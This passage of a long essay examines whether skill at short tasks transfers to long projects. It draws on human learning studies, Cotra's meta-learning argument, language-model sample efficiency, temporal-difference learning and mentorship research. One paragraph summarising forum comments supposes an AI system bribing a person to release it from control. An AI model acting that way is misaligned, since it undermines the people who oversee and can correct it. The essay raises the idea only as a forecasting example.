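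It was hard to say what counted as an element, and the explanation is circular if psychologists infer shared elements only from the transfer they are trying to explain. In the 1980s Mark Singley and John Anderson avoided this problem by listing the elements in advance. They described the skill of using a text editor as a set of small rules for what to do in each situation, then taught people several editors in turn. People who had learned one editor that worked line by line needed very little practice to learn another, because most of the rules were the same even where the commands differed. They gained less when they moved to an editor that displayed a full screen of text. Anderson (1993) reports that research of this kind also made it possible to teach geometry proofs and computer programming much faster.

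Explaining the principle behind a task can help people adapt when the task changes. In 1908 Charles Judd asked schoolboys to throw darts at an underwater target. Water bends light, so the target was not quite where it appeared to be. Judd explained this to half of the boys beforehand. At first the explanation made no difference, but when he changed the depth of the water, the boys who had heard it adapted better than the others.

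Transfer is much weaker between tasks that have little in common. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled experiments on whether chess lessons, music lessons and memory exercises improve children's schoolwork or general mental ability. In their reviews of 2016 and 2017, the average benefit of chess was about a third of a standard deviation, enough to move an average pupil from the middle of a class of 100 to about 37th place. The average benefit of music was about a sixth of a standard deviation. These benefits shrank to almost nothing in experiments where the comparison group also took up a new activity, so much of the gain may have come from novelty and extra attention. Memory exercises raised children's scores on similar memory tests by nearly half a standard deviation, but on other tests by only about an eighth.

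*Efficiency and Innovation in Transfer* cites some psychologists who find hardly any evidence of transfer in this literature and others who see it everywhere. Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, blamed the disagreement on comparisons between unlike experiments, and proposed nine dimensions for classifying them. Three concern what carries over: how specific the skill is, how researchers measure the improvement, and whether people must think of using the skill without being prompted. The other six measure how far apart learning and use are in field of knowledge, place, time, purpose, social setting and medium. Barnett and Ceci found substantial evidence for transfer under some conditions, but no tests of the critical conditions for many important questions. They thought it was a mistake to look for a single effect size for far transfer, meaning transfer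 between very different situations.

Task length is not one of their nine dimensions. They use elapsed time to mean the gap between learning a skill and using it. The best-known framework for comparing these experiments therefore doesn't cover the step from short tasks to long ones.

### Whether people can combine the parts they have practised

Chess and school mathematics share few steps, but a biologist who designs an experiment in the tenth month of a project is using a skill she has practised for years in the same field, perhaps at the same bench. Sala and Gobet's results provide little evidence about transfer between such similar tasks. They are more relevant to an executive who moves from a supermarket chain to a drug company, or to the idea that practice at puzzles would prepare someone for any long project.

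Even in a familiar field, people who have learned the parts may not be able to put them together. In *Practice Schedules and the Use of Component Skills in Problem Solving*, Carlson and Yaure (1990) had people practise calculating with Boolean functions (rules such as "and" and "or" for combining yes-or-no values) and then solve problems that required these skills. People who had practised the functions in random order solved the problems better than people who had practised one function at a time. Most jobs are closer to random order. A biologist, for example, may read a paper, repair an incubator and argue over a result in one afternoon. That variety favours the transfer view, but the result also means that two people who have done the same number of short tasks may not be equally prepared for a long project.

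Practicing the parts of a task separately helps much less when people must do them at the same time. *An Investigation of Varying Amounts of Component-Task Practice on Dual-Task Performance* (1980) compared people with different amounts of practice at single tasks and at pairs of tasks. Practicing single tasks did little to help people do two at once, while practicing two at once helped a lot. Training researchers therefore tend to recommend separate practice for parts that follow one another, but not for parts that happen together.

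The biologist does one task at a time, such as reading papers or operating on a mouse, but over months the parts of a research project overlap. The biologist has to plan the budget, the order of experiments and a student's thesis deadline together, because each limits the others. Coordinating them may be a separate skill, as it was for people doing two tasks at once. But the comparison is loose, because those people had to divide their attention from second to second, while the biologist has days to think.

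People may also need experience of a whole task to find out which parts are worth practising. Goettl and Shute (1996) studied training for a complex spatial task using a method called backward transfer, in which people first learn the whole task and researchers then see which parts they have improved at. Similarly, a laboratory that trains students on small assignments may depend on a professor who has finished long projects to choose those assignments well.

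The most direct experiment on people would keep one group on eight-hour assignments for years and then give its members a two-year project, but nobody is likely to run it. Researchers can vary the length of training tasks for AI systems, as Kim, Cho and colleagues did in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026).

### Slow changes and rare crises

*The Scale Problem in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the main objection to the transfer view. A model trained on fifteen-second episodes may learn how objects fall and collide, but probably not how people organise in long political struggles. The post accepts that some long events pose no difficulty. A train ride takes hours, but the passenger moves along with the train at every moment, so a model that understands each moment can work out the whole journey. The difficulty comes from factors that hardly vary within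 an episode, or that nobody can observe directly, such as what people privately intend. Even in physics, an effect that is negligible over seconds can be important over years.

Suppose a company loses 1% of its customers' remaining goodwill every week. After two years it has lost 65%. The loss in one working day is only about 0.2%, and if the daily change also varies at random by about 5 percentage points, nobody will notice the decline that day. Someone who recorded the change on many separate days could detect the decline, because random variation averages out. But they would need more than 600 days before the error in the average was as small as the daily loss, and they would have to be measuring goodwill already.

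A commenter on the post makes a similar point about rare crises. A chief executive is more likely to meet a recession or a sudden shift in the market during a long plan than a short one, so long plans have to survive more surprises. If a crisis has a 10% chance of starting in any year, the chance of at least one in five years is 41%, and the chance of one starting on a given working day is about one in 2,400. A learner with 10,000 one-day assignments would see about four crises begin, but each assignment would end before the learner found out which response had worked.

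Another reply to the post plays down the importance of rare events because they usually don't happen and people handle them badly too. A program that has learned from centuries of market data might be better prepared for a crash than a trader who has lived through one. The first commenter agreed that people handle rare events badly, but pointed out that generals who had studied every earlier war still made new kinds of mistakes. A further comment argues that extra time can make a task easier, because people can use it to hire help, try several approaches or recover from mistakes.

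Commenters disagree most strongly about how much a short episode reveals about the long term. One argues that even a photograph of a building contains evidence about what people do over decades. Somebody built it to last, and people go in because they work there, many of them to support families. An AI system with only fifteen minutes to act might still need to understand these long-term motives. If it tried to bribe someone to release it, it would help to know that the person hated the job and planned to leave within three months.

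The post's author replied that a system can learn long-term patterns from short episodes only for factors that visibly vary within them, and asked how the system would work out why people enter the building. The commenter suggested that it could read stories and other human writing, which is a different source of skill from practice at short tasks. The commenter also conceded that a model would have to be very capable already before it was worth learning about families to slightly improve its performance over fifteen minutes. The post's author then tentatively suggested that they might not really disagree.

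Their exchange leaves out that people at work can learn about slow changes by comparing tasks, because a factor that barely changes during one task can differ a great deal between tasks. A doctor sees patients of every age in a week and learns a lot about ageing without following anyone for eighty years. Similarly, a biologist who helps with small jobs on ten projects will see some in their first month and others in their twentieth. This answers much of the objection about slow change, but it can mislead. The projects that reach a twentieth month are those that nobody cancelled, just as the oldest patients are those who survived, so someone who sees only a small part of each project may mistake the habits of the surviving projects for the causes of their success. Comparing projects also doesn't help with changes that affect every project at once, such as a gradual loss of public support for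 a whole field.

Predicting the long term is also different from planning for it. Commenters point out that a program with an accurate model of short events can plan far ahead by linking many predictions, and that its developers need only change a setting to make it do so. This depends on the model being accurate, because an influence too small to matter in one prediction can dominate after a thousand. One commenter who separates the two skills still thinks that some lessons a first-rate chief executive needs would never appear in short episodes.

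The objection is weak for most of the biologist's daily skills, because she can see within hours that a procedure has failed. It is much stronger for the remaining decisions. Whether a question will still matter in two years depends on slow changes in the field, and whether to abandon a project may depend on a kind of trouble she has never seen. According to the post, there may be some project length, perhaps weeks, beyond which people can extrapolate to longer projects easily enough. If so, a learner might need assignments that last several weeks, but not several years.

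### How a first long project should go

If the transfer view is right, a skilled person's first long project should already go fairly well. A biologist with ten years of experience in short tasks should do far better on her first two-year project than a beginner, and only slightly worse than an equally skilled colleague on his fifth. Her mistakes should mostly be in decisions that short tasks don't teach, such as taking on a question that isn't worth two years or persisting too long with a failing approach. If long projects instead teach something essential that short tasks can't, first attempts should go badly even for people who excel at short tasks, and performance should improve greatly over the next one or two projects.

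Ordinary career records can't easily distinguish these patterns. Most scientists do their first long project as doctoral students, under a supervisor who has finished several and who often chose the question, so the project's success partly reflects the supervisor's experience. New chief executives have usually run a division first, which involves multi-year projects of its own. A fair test would compare people who are equally good at the short tasks but have finished different numbers of long projects, and would let them all choose their own questions.

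## The view that evolution made people efficient learners

Someone's first long project might also go well because of inherited abilities. On this view, people need few long episodes because their ancestors' lives were themselves long episodes, each lasting months or years, and natural selection preserved the traits that helped those ancestors leave offspring. The biologist's thirty lines of research come on top of hundreds of millions of generations of selection, a history that an AI system lacks.

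If this view is right, the fourth premise of the counting argument is false, because something other than short tasks explains how people become so competent after seeing so few outcomes. A developer could give a model any number of short tasks and still leave out what people have from birth. How much that matters depends on whether evolution gave people inclinations that suit long-term aims or made them better at learning in general.

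### Inherited inclinations

In machine learning, a prior is what a learner assumes or prefers before it sees any data. Some people in the debate over AI forecasts think humans inherit priors for long-term planning. They argue that no lifetime contains enough long projects to teach planning from scratch, but evolutionary history does. They conclude that people are born with an instinctive grasp of how to pursue distant goals, and that later training builds on it. A language model has to reconstruct that grasp from text, and few texts record a long plan from beginning to end.

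Even a simple inherited inclination could help a great deal. Curiosity is a good example, because researchers have built versions of it into machines. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player must climb ladders and jump over a skull to reach a key before scoring any points, so a program that presses buttons at random almost never gets a reward to learn from. Agent57, a DeepMind program, received an extra reward for reaching situations it had rarely encountered. It beat the standard human score on all 57 games in a common test set, including this one, although it needed far more practice than a person does. If natural selection gave people a similar taste for novelty, that taste could keep a scientist exploring through months without a result.

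But a drive to keep going doesn't help the biologist judge when to stop. Someone who is stubborn by nature will finish more projects, including some they should have abandoned in the first month. Inherited inclinations therefore better explain why people attempt long projects than why they are good at them.

### What a genome can hold

The size of the human genome limits how much information a person can inherit genetically. The genome has about three billion letters, and each carries two bits because it can be any of four chemical bases. The total is six billion bits, or 750 megabytes, which is the figure Cotra uses. The brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses. Storing one bit about each would take nearly 17,000 times the genome's capacity, so most of the detail in an adult brain must come from growth and experience.

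*The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay on why AI systems need so much data, makes a similar comparison with language models, whose parameters fill terabytes. It concludes that evolution can't have done the equivalent of pre-training. Evolution more likely found good settings for the learning process and good goals for it to pursue, and the brain still learns its connections during a person's lifetime.

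Those settings and goals could still be very valuable. The genome is too small to contain a trained brain, but it has plenty of room for inclinations or a good way of learning. Its six billion bits are 200 million times as many as thirty pass-or-fail outcomes can provide. Most of the genome has nothing to do with learning, but even a thousandth of it would leave six million bits for rules about when to explore, whom to imitate and how much to risk.

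The history of science and business is another reason to doubt that people inherit much detailed skill at long projects. None of our distant ancestors ran a clinical trial or merged two companies, not even the farmers of five thousand years ago, whose genes were probably much like ours. Most of what changed since then must have come from people teaching one another. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, compares the speed of learning within a lifetime with the speed of natural selection. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while natural selection slightly changes how common some genes are. Culture passes on part of what each generation learns and gives the next generation better material to learn from. A modern scientist may therefore benefit from a great deal of long experience that earlier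 generations passed on through culture rather than genes.

A general ability to learn would avoid this objection, because it could have evolved for one purpose and be useful for another. Cotra points out that mice, crows and dogs can learn to do things their ancestors never had to do. People spend months training dogs to guide the blind or find bombs, for example. She thinks natural selection therefore probably favoured efficient learning itself, and she bases her main argument for long training episodes on that idea.

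### The meta-learning argument

The argument has four steps.

1. A transformative model must learn new skills and ideas about as efficiently as a person. If it is going to replace workers across the economy, it will have to pick up many different jobs after it has been put to work. If it is going to speed up research more than tenfold, human researchers won't be able to keep up and teach it each new idea.
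2. Present training methods are much less efficient than people. The standard method, gradient descent, adjusts a model's parameters slightly after each batch of examples to reduce its errors. It applies the same rule to every example, while a person can think about what one surprising result means. Researchers had used gradient descent for decades without a dramatic improvement in its efficiency, so Cotra thought they were unlikely to write a learning method by hand that could match people. They would probably have to use meta-learning, which means training a model so that it becomes good at learning new things.
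3. Natural selection made people efficient learners over a very large number of generations, which typically lasted months or years. It shaped the structure of the brain, its motivation and attention, and the way it develops in childhood.
4. It may therefore take months or years of experience to tell which of two similar models is the better learner. That length of time is the effective horizon, H.

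The last step involves two kinds of learning. The first happens within a training episode, when the model has to learn something unfamiliar, such as a new job, using whatever internal process it has. The second happens at the end of the episode, when the developer scores how well the model learned and adjusts its parameters so that it will learn slightly better next time. If the job takes a year to learn, the developer needs a subjective year of computation to get each score.

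As evidence for the second step, Cotra estimates that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about as much text as a person could read in 3,000 years. It was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that depends on language. The argument uses only the length of a generation from evolution, so it doesn't imply that training must repeat all of evolution's computation. Cotra calls this a naive starting point that could turn out much too high.

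Long episodes could account for most of the compute used in training even if they were rare. If 1% of the data points last a year and the rest take a few seconds, the average horizon is about 3.7 days, nearly 10,000 times the median of Cotra's short-horizon class. If 10% last a year, the average is over a month.

However, the small size of the genome gives a reason to expect far fewer. Cotra suggests that it could indicate how much there is to learn from long episodes, even in a model with many more parameters. Suppose long episodes have to set only as many parameters as there are bytes in the genome, about 7.5 × 10⁸ out of 3 × 10¹⁴. Under the scaling rule in her formula, the long episodes would then make up a fraction

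(7.5 × 10⁸ / 3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 1/30,000

of the data points that the whole model needs. If each lasts a year and the remaining data points are very short, the average horizon is only about 17 minutes. That is at the boundary between her short and medium classes. So evolution could have given people something essential that takes years to evaluate, and H could still be fairly short.

### Learning an unfamiliar video game

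Cotra's estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model that learns a new video game as quickly as a person does is an example of meta-learning on a smaller scale. With her values for K and α and the model's three billion parameters, the number of data points is

1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 65 billion

The model would need that many one-hour attempts at learning a game, which add up to more than seven million years of play, before it could learn the next game in an afternoon.

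Cotra used the estimate to explain why meta-learning had achieved so little by 2020. She knew of no strong demonstration of a model learning something new that would take a person several minutes to learn. By her estimate, a model that learned to play new games would cost $200 million, so it wasn't surprising that nobody had paid for one. She also used the example to argue against the idea that long episodes need to teach only a genome's worth of information. Mice have a genome about as large as ours, so on that assumption a games-learning model would have cost less than $3 million. Researchers had tried to build such models and failed, which she took as substantial evidence that the job was harder than the assumption implied. But they might have failed because they used the wrong method, in which case their failures are weak evidence about how much there is to learn.

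Later programs have weakened the second step of her argument, the claim that researchers would struggle to write an efficient learning method by hand. EfficientZero V2, published in 2024, learns an Atari game from about two hours of play, without first being trained on billions of games. As it plays, it builds a model of how the game works, uses the model to predict the results of possible moves, and keeps learning from earlier play. Its median score on a standard set of 26 games was 1.29, where random play scores 0 and the human benchmark is 1.

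EfficientZero V2 beat the human benchmark on only 15 of the 26 games, though, and did extremely badly on some of the others. In *Private Eye*, a detective game, it scored 100 points, while people scored about 70,000. Most of the games it lost required careful exploration or had long waits between rewards, as long projects do. Its success therefore shows that a hand-written method can learn quickly when feedback is frequent, but not whether evolution gave people something extra for learning when feedback is rare.

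Language models have also become efficient learners in one respect without any long training episodes. A leading model can often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after seeing a single example, or a new piece of software after reading the instructions. This ability, called in-context learning, came from training models to predict the next token. Cotra knew that GPT-3 could do this, but thought it had managed only tasks that a person would understand from the description and finish in under a minute. Models can now pick up the conventions of a large codebase within one session, so short-horizon training can produce learners that adapt over longer periods than she had seen.

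The fourth step also has a problem, because a developer can measure learning directly, while natural selection could reward fast learning only through its effect on how many offspring an animal left over its lifetime. To compare how fast two models learn a game, a developer need only let each play for an hour. Cotra's own example assumes an hour, even though mice and people took far longer to reproduce. The horizon for meta-learning should therefore depend on how long the skill takes to learn.

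For a skill that takes a person months to learn, the horizon could still be months. A developer could avoid that long horizon only if models that are good at learning within an hour are also good at learning over months. This question resembles the disagreement about transfer from short tasks to long ones, except that the skill that has to transfer is the ability to learn. Some forecasters think that current models are closer to people at adapting within a single session than at learning over weeks or months, which suggests that the transfer is incomplete.

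### Whether people are only efficient at long projects

People may need few long projects because they need few examples of anything. Kokotajlo, a philosophy PhD student before he worked on AI forecasting, made this point in reply to the claim that someone educated on eight-hour assignments would probably succeed at a year-long project. His own students had floundered when they moved from three-paragraph essays to long papers. He thinks people who do research projects well have usually done at least a few of similar length, and that they need only a few because people learn efficiently from data in general, not because long tasks are special.

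He also thought training data was enough to explain why AI systems had difficulty with long tasks. A new model first predicts the next token about ten trillion times. It then attempts perhaps ten million puzzles, bug fixes and other short tasks. People then ask it to rebuild a video game or do original research over several days, although it has never had to learn and adapt for that long.

Kokotajlo's explanation is a serious problem for the counting argument, because people with a general talent for learning would need only a few long projects even if nothing transferred from short tasks. It would also mean that a less efficient learner needs more long projects. If a machine needed 100,000 times as many examples of everything as a person does, then by a very rough calculation thirty projects would become three million. That is still far fewer than the ten trillion year-long episodes in Shah's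 version of Cotra's estimate, so the explanation does not restore the full long-horizon forecast.

The forecaster who had made the claim about eight-hour assignments replied that people can learn from the long task while doing it. An AI system could do so too in principle, but it learns too little from one task for this to help. He still thought people could often take on much larger projects than any they had done before by adapting as they went. Kokotajlo said that they mostly agreed, and that the ability to keep learning efficiently over a long task did seem to be a real difference between people and AI systems. They still disagreed more about whether someone with no experience of long projects would usually succeed at the first one.

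If people learned only from whether each project succeeded or failed, even a perfect learner could get no more than thirty bits from thirty projects. An efficient learner must therefore get most of its advantage from what happens during a project, or from good assumptions it had at the start. For example, a new laboratory head might notice in the third month that meetings go badly when nobody has seen the data beforehand, and change how the group works long before anyone knows whether the project has succeeded. The ability to learn during a project would help someone on their first long project as well as on later ones.

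### How much less efficient machines are

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) argues that AI systems still lacked this ability to learn on the job. At a dinner Patel describes, a biologist said that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a network to do that. Patel thinks the researcher overlooked that the biologist is valuable because she can learn each new task from a little practice or a colleague's explanation. Every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the next day she will have another small task peculiar to hers, so it would never be worth building a separate training programme for every task.

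Patel also points out that AI companies pay other firms to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, which would be a waste if AI models were about to learn such skills on the job. Patel expected companies to make progress on continual learning, meaning learning that continues once a model is in use, but thought reaching the human level might take another five to ten years.

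*The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates the size of the gap. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. That is 50,000 times as much language as the person at ten trillion tokens, and 500,000 times at a hundred trillion. These estimates compare how much each learner takes in and don't measure how much a model would need to reach a person's level, because companies train on so much text partly to teach models far more facts than anyone knows.

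The ratio also depends on what counts as data. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006, from measurements on guinea pigs, that a human retina sends about ten million bits a second to the brain. If the second eye adds 20% more information, a twelve-year-old who has been awake for 200 million seconds has received about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits through their eyes. Forty trillion tokens of text at four bits each come to 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this measure, the child has had fifteen times as much data as the model.

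*The data black hole* answers this well by pointing out that people blind from birth are as intelligent as anyone else, so visual information can't be what makes people efficient learners. It adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading are just as capable, though they take in far less than 200 million words.

Another possible explanation is that the brain is larger. It has at least 100 trillion synapses, about twenty times as many as the essay's estimate of five trillion parameters for a leading model, and larger models learn more from each example. But there is a limit to how much size can help. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that a language model's average error in predicting text roughly follows the rule

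error = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.
- A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers estimated from training runs. Both a and b are about 0.3.

When a developer divides a computing budget well between size and data, the second and third terms are about equal. Making the model infinitely large removes the second term, so the third can double without raising the total error. With b at 0.3, the developer could then cut the data by a factor of 2^(1/0.3), or about ten. A tenfold cut is far too small to close a 50,000-fold gap, so if the comparison of words is fair, people must differ from these models in some way other than size.

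### Efficiency that comes from earlier learning

Some of the gap exists only because people start with more knowledge. A teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours, but has already spent sixteen years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. A driving system that starts from nothing has to learn all of this from its driving data.

In 2018, Dubey and colleagues measured how much prior knowledge helps people play a video game. People played a simple game with platforms, ladders, monsters and a key. The researchers then disguised these things, for example by replacing objects with plain blocks and using background patterns to hide which surfaces a player could stand on. When they combined several of these changes, the average time to finish rose from under two minutes to over twenty. People explored almost at random, and many said they resorted to memorising moves.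 In a smaller version of the game, most of these changes made little difference to a reinforcement learning program, because it had started without any information about what ladders or keys were for.

So people learn a new game quickly largely because they understand it before they start. But the experiment can't show where that understanding came from. People have to learn that keys open doors, while an expectation that objects fall might be partly inborn. The more of this understanding people learned earlier in life rather than inherited, the more the result supports the transfer view over the evolutionary view.

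A fairer comparison is between a person and a model that have both already learned a great deal. *The data black hole* makes this comparison using programming languages. An educated person can learn another language without a hundred teachers, while a model that has read much of the internet still needs examples and explanations from at least hundreds of experts for each new skill. This comparison is the most relevant to long projects, because experts also attempt their first one after many years of education. However, it describes how companies choose to train models, and they may use hundreds of experts because it is profitable. A company pays once to teach a model a skill and can then sell it in billions of sessions, so it has little reason to use fewer examples.

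Puzzles that give people and models the same few examples avoid this problem. In the *ARC-AGI-2* test, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The essay *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence* argues that language models rely mainly on skills they have already practised. A comment on it reports that the best models solve about 80% of these puzzles, roughly as many as people do. GPT-5.5, the top model at the time, used 40,000 to 60,000 tokens of reasoning and cost $1.87 per puzzle, while people can solve most of the puzzles at a glance.

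The comment treats this as a sign that the models are weak at unfamiliar problems. But the models learn from as few examples as people do, though they use more computation. They may have had more practice than it seems, because a Gemini model referred to the standard colours of the grids when its input contained only numbers. Even so, the result suggests that a model with enough preparation can learn a simple rule from two or three examples. However, a puzzle takes minutes, while the biologist has to keep learning for two years.

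### Projects that nobody has done before

People sometimes complete long projects with nobody else's attempt to learn from, as did the first teams to sequence a genome or land a probe on a comet. Critics of comparing human and machine sample efficiency ask what the term could mean when there are no samples. Other forecasters reply that one can still ask how much a person and a machine would each learn from the same experience, including experience on the job. They accept that this measure does not apply to tasks people do without learning anything, and that it is often hard to tell learning from other kinds of thinking.

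Opening a restaurant shows why the distinction is hard to draw. A developer who wanted an AI system to run one might collect emails and accounts from hundreds of successful restaurants, or build a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. A first-time owner does neither. She may have worked as a waiter and managed a household budget, and she can change the menu in the second week if customers keep leaving the fish. But she would probably also do better with a good simulator, and she might pay for one if she could copy what she learned to the manager of every future branch.

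She has never run a restaurant before, so her general efficiency at learning can only help her make better use of other experience, such as what she learned as a waiter and what she notices after opening. If she gets a useful signal from almost every meal, she may also need less inborn learning ability than her lack of experience running restaurants suggests.

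## The view that experts get far more feedback than final outcomes

A restaurant owner who learns something from every meal gets thousands of signals before she knows whether the restaurant will survive. People who hold the feedback view think most experts are in her position, and that the counting argument is wrong to count only final outcomes. The biologist also learns from signals within each project and from her colleagues' projects, so she isn't limited to what thirty final outcomes can teach her.

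### Learning from the next stage

Computer scientists worked out long ago how a learner can benefit from a project before it ends. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers. It didn't wait for the end of the game to judge a move. It adjusted its estimate of each position to bring it closer to its estimate of the positions that followed. This method is now called temporal-difference learning, and its simplest rule is

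V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

- s is the current situation and s′ is the next one.
- V(s) is the learner's estimate of how well things will turn out from s. The arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old estimate.
- r is any actual reward that arrives between the two situations. In a long project it is usually zero until the end.
- α (alpha) is the learning rate, between 0 and 1, which sets how far each correction moves the estimate.
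- γ (gamma) is the discount factor, also between 0 and 1, which sets how much weight later results get. At 1, they get full weight.

Suppose the biologist thinks a project with promising pilot data has a 30% chance of success. She repeats the pilot with more mice and the effect holds. In her view, projects that get this far succeed 60% of the time. With α at 0.1 and γ at 1, her new estimate for promising pilot data is

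0.30 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.60 − 0.30) = 0.33

She has learned something about pilot data, even though the project may run for another year. If the effect had vanished and left the project with a 10% chance, her estimate would have fallen to 0.28. Thirty projects of 20 stages each give her 600 such corrections.

These corrections also help separate good decisions from good luck. Suppose she tries a new method and gets messy data. Nine in ten projects with data this messy have failed, but this one happens to succeed. Someone who learns only from outcomes would conclude that the method works well. Temporal-difference learning would lower the method's value, because it led to a situation that usually ends badly. Richard Sutton, who named the technique in 1988, used a similar example from game playing.

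However, the corrections are worthless without some final outcomes. If a team believes at every stage that its project has a 60% chance of success, each estimate agrees with the next, so comparing them changes nothing, even if every such project fails. The rule compares an estimate with an actual result only at the last stage. No further situation follows, so V(s′) is zero and r is the result, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

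That result also takes many projects to affect the estimates for early stages. Suppose the learner starts with every estimate at zero and all thirty projects succeed. In the first project, only the estimate for the last stage changes, because the rule compares every earlier estimate with another zero. The estimate for the second-to-last stage first changes in the second project, and the estimate for the first stage doesn't change until the twentieth. Of the 600 corrections, 190 change nothing. Even with α as high as 0.5, the estimate for the first stage is only 0.05 after thirty projects, when it should be 1.

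So 600 corrections are worth much less than 600 outcomes to someone who starts from nothing. They are worth far more to someone who already has good estimates for the later stages, because even the first project can then correct the estimates for the early stages. A supervisor provides such an estimate by saying that an effect usually holds up once two other people have repeated it. The feedback view is therefore strongest when the biologist gets estimates from other people's outcomes and refines them through their own projects.

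### A simulated labyrinth

*From T-Mazes to Labyrinths* (Denrell, Fang and Levinthal, 2004) simulated how much organisations gain from this kind of learning. Each simulated organisation had to find the one correct combination of ten yes-or-no choices, out of 1,024 possible combinations. It could change one choice at a time, and it got no reward until it reached the right combination. In each of 1,000 simulations, an organisation solved the problem 100 times from random starting points. In one version, organisations learned only from the final reward, while in the other they also gave credit to any move that led to a situation they already valued.

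The first search took more than 1,000 moves on average. By the hundredth, organisations that used their own estimates needed about 22 moves, while those that learned only from the final reward needed about 192. Much of the improvement came between the fifth and twentieth searches, well within the biologist's thirty projects. The organisations that learned only from the reward knew which move to make when they were one move from the solution, but moved at random everywhere else.

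Even the better learners never mapped the whole labyrinth. They still wandered at the start of some searches, but once they reached a familiar part, 92% of their moves took them closer to the solution. Denrell and colleagues describe these learners as having a few clues rather than full causal knowledge. People may be competent at long projects in the same way, recognising a good position without being able to say what produced it.

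The researchers also let organisations credit the last thirty moves before a success instead of only the last one. These organisations improved faster at first but ended up slower, because most of the thirty moves had been random wandering, which they then repeated as a routine. An executive who copies everything the company did before a successful product launch makes the same mistake. But an executive with only ten ventures in a career may still gain more from quick lessons, even if they are partly superstition, than from accurate ones that come too late.

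In the simulation, replacing people made organisations slower, especially when those who left knew the last steps before the solution. A good early move helps only if whoever acts next knows how to continue. This is evidence that a long project does not pass easily along a chain of short-term employees, though the simulated newcomers knew nothing and got no handover.

Real projects are harder in other ways. The biologist's field changes while she works and many of her projects fail, whereas the labyrinth stayed the same for 100 searches and every search eventually succeeded.

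### When early signals mislead

Temporal-difference learning also assumes that what people see early on is related to what happens later. Doctors in the 1980s had good reason to believe this about extra heartbeats, because heart-attack survivors who had many of them were more likely to die suddenly. Doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats, and monitors soon showed whether the beats had decreased. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, in about 1,500 patients whose extra beats had responded to one of them. Half received the drug and half a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

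Before the trial, doctors had received quick, clear feedback on a great many patients, but it had led them to treat patients in a way that did harm. The trial corrected them by comparing deaths, the outcome that mattered, which no amount of further monitoring would have done.

Progress can also look like failure. Denrell and colleagues describe an experiment in which two people exchanged cards to get a particular card into a target area, and sometimes had to move it away from the target first. Similarly, a biologist who spends four months building a better way to measure infections will have fewer results by then than a rival who starts immediately with a poor method. If she learns from monthly progress, she may learn to avoid the slower but better approach.

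People sometimes ignore accurate early signals. *Making the Most of Failure*, published in strategy+business, compares two space shuttle flights. In 2002 Atlantis lost insulating foam at launch but completed its mission, and NASA investigated very little. In January 2003 Columbia also lost foam, and the damage destroyed the shuttle and killed its crew of seven. Investigators then examined 30,000 documents, interviewed more than 200 people and recommended 29 changes. The foam loss on Atlantis was useful feedback, but the successful landing made it easy to dismiss.

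### Learning from other people's outcomes

An expert sees many more outcomes if we also count other people's projects. Suppose the biologist works alongside ten colleagues who each finish a project every two years. Over a thirty-five-year career, she will see 175 of their projects end. Her own thirty projects are enough to check only one candidate rule with an error rate of 10%. If she understood her colleagues' projects as well as her own, and luck played no part in them, those 175 outcomes would be enough to choose among about two million rules at the same error rate.

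People can learn more from an event than its result. In their 1991 essay *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz ask how organisations learn when "history is not generous with experience". They draw on cases rather than an experiment. One answer is that organisations study a rare event in great detail and imagine how it might have ended differently. An airline can also learn from near-collisions, which gives it more events to study than its accidents alone. But a near-collision is evidence both that the danger is real and that the safeguards work. March and colleagues accept that people using such methods may not agree on what happened, let alone interpret it correctly.

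Much of this learning happens through apprenticeship. A doctoral student hears a supervisor say that a result looks too clean, or sees the supervisor abandon a project that still seems promising. The supervisor may have developed that judgement over twenty years of seeing how projects turn out, but the student can learn from it immediately.

Yifang Ma, Satyam Mukherjee and Brian Uzzi (2020) used records of nearly 40,000 scientists, who published about 1.2 million papers between 1960 and 2017, to measure how much mentors matter. Good students tend to find famous mentors, so a simple comparison would not separate the student's talent from the mentor's help. The researchers therefore matched mentors who had similar records at the time, only some of whom later won a major prize, and compared their students. Students of the future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves,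 join the US National Academy of Sciences or become leaders in their fields.

The most successful students worked on their own topics and wrote few of their papers with the mentor, so they had probably learned more than techniques. Choosing a good question is hard to learn from short tasks, but a mentor who does it well might pass on the skill. However, the comparison doesn't rule out that some students recognised a rising scientist before the prize committees did, or that a famous mentor's recommendation helped them later.

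#### Surgeons and rocket launches

In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino separated people's own outcomes from those of their colleagues. They studied 71 surgeons in Massachusetts who were learning to operate on the heart without stopping it, a technique then about a year old. Their data cover 6,516 operations between 1999 and 2009, and they counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital. They estimated how the risk that a surgeon's next patient would die changed with the number of earlier successes and failures, adjusting for the patient's health, the surgeon, the hospital and the date.

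| Earlier outcome | Change in the odds that the next patient dies |
|---|---|
| One more success of the surgeon's own | 0.7% lower |
| One more failure of the surgeon's own | 19% higher |
| One more success by a colleague at the same hospital | No clear change |
| One more failure by a colleague at the same hospital | 3.5% lower |

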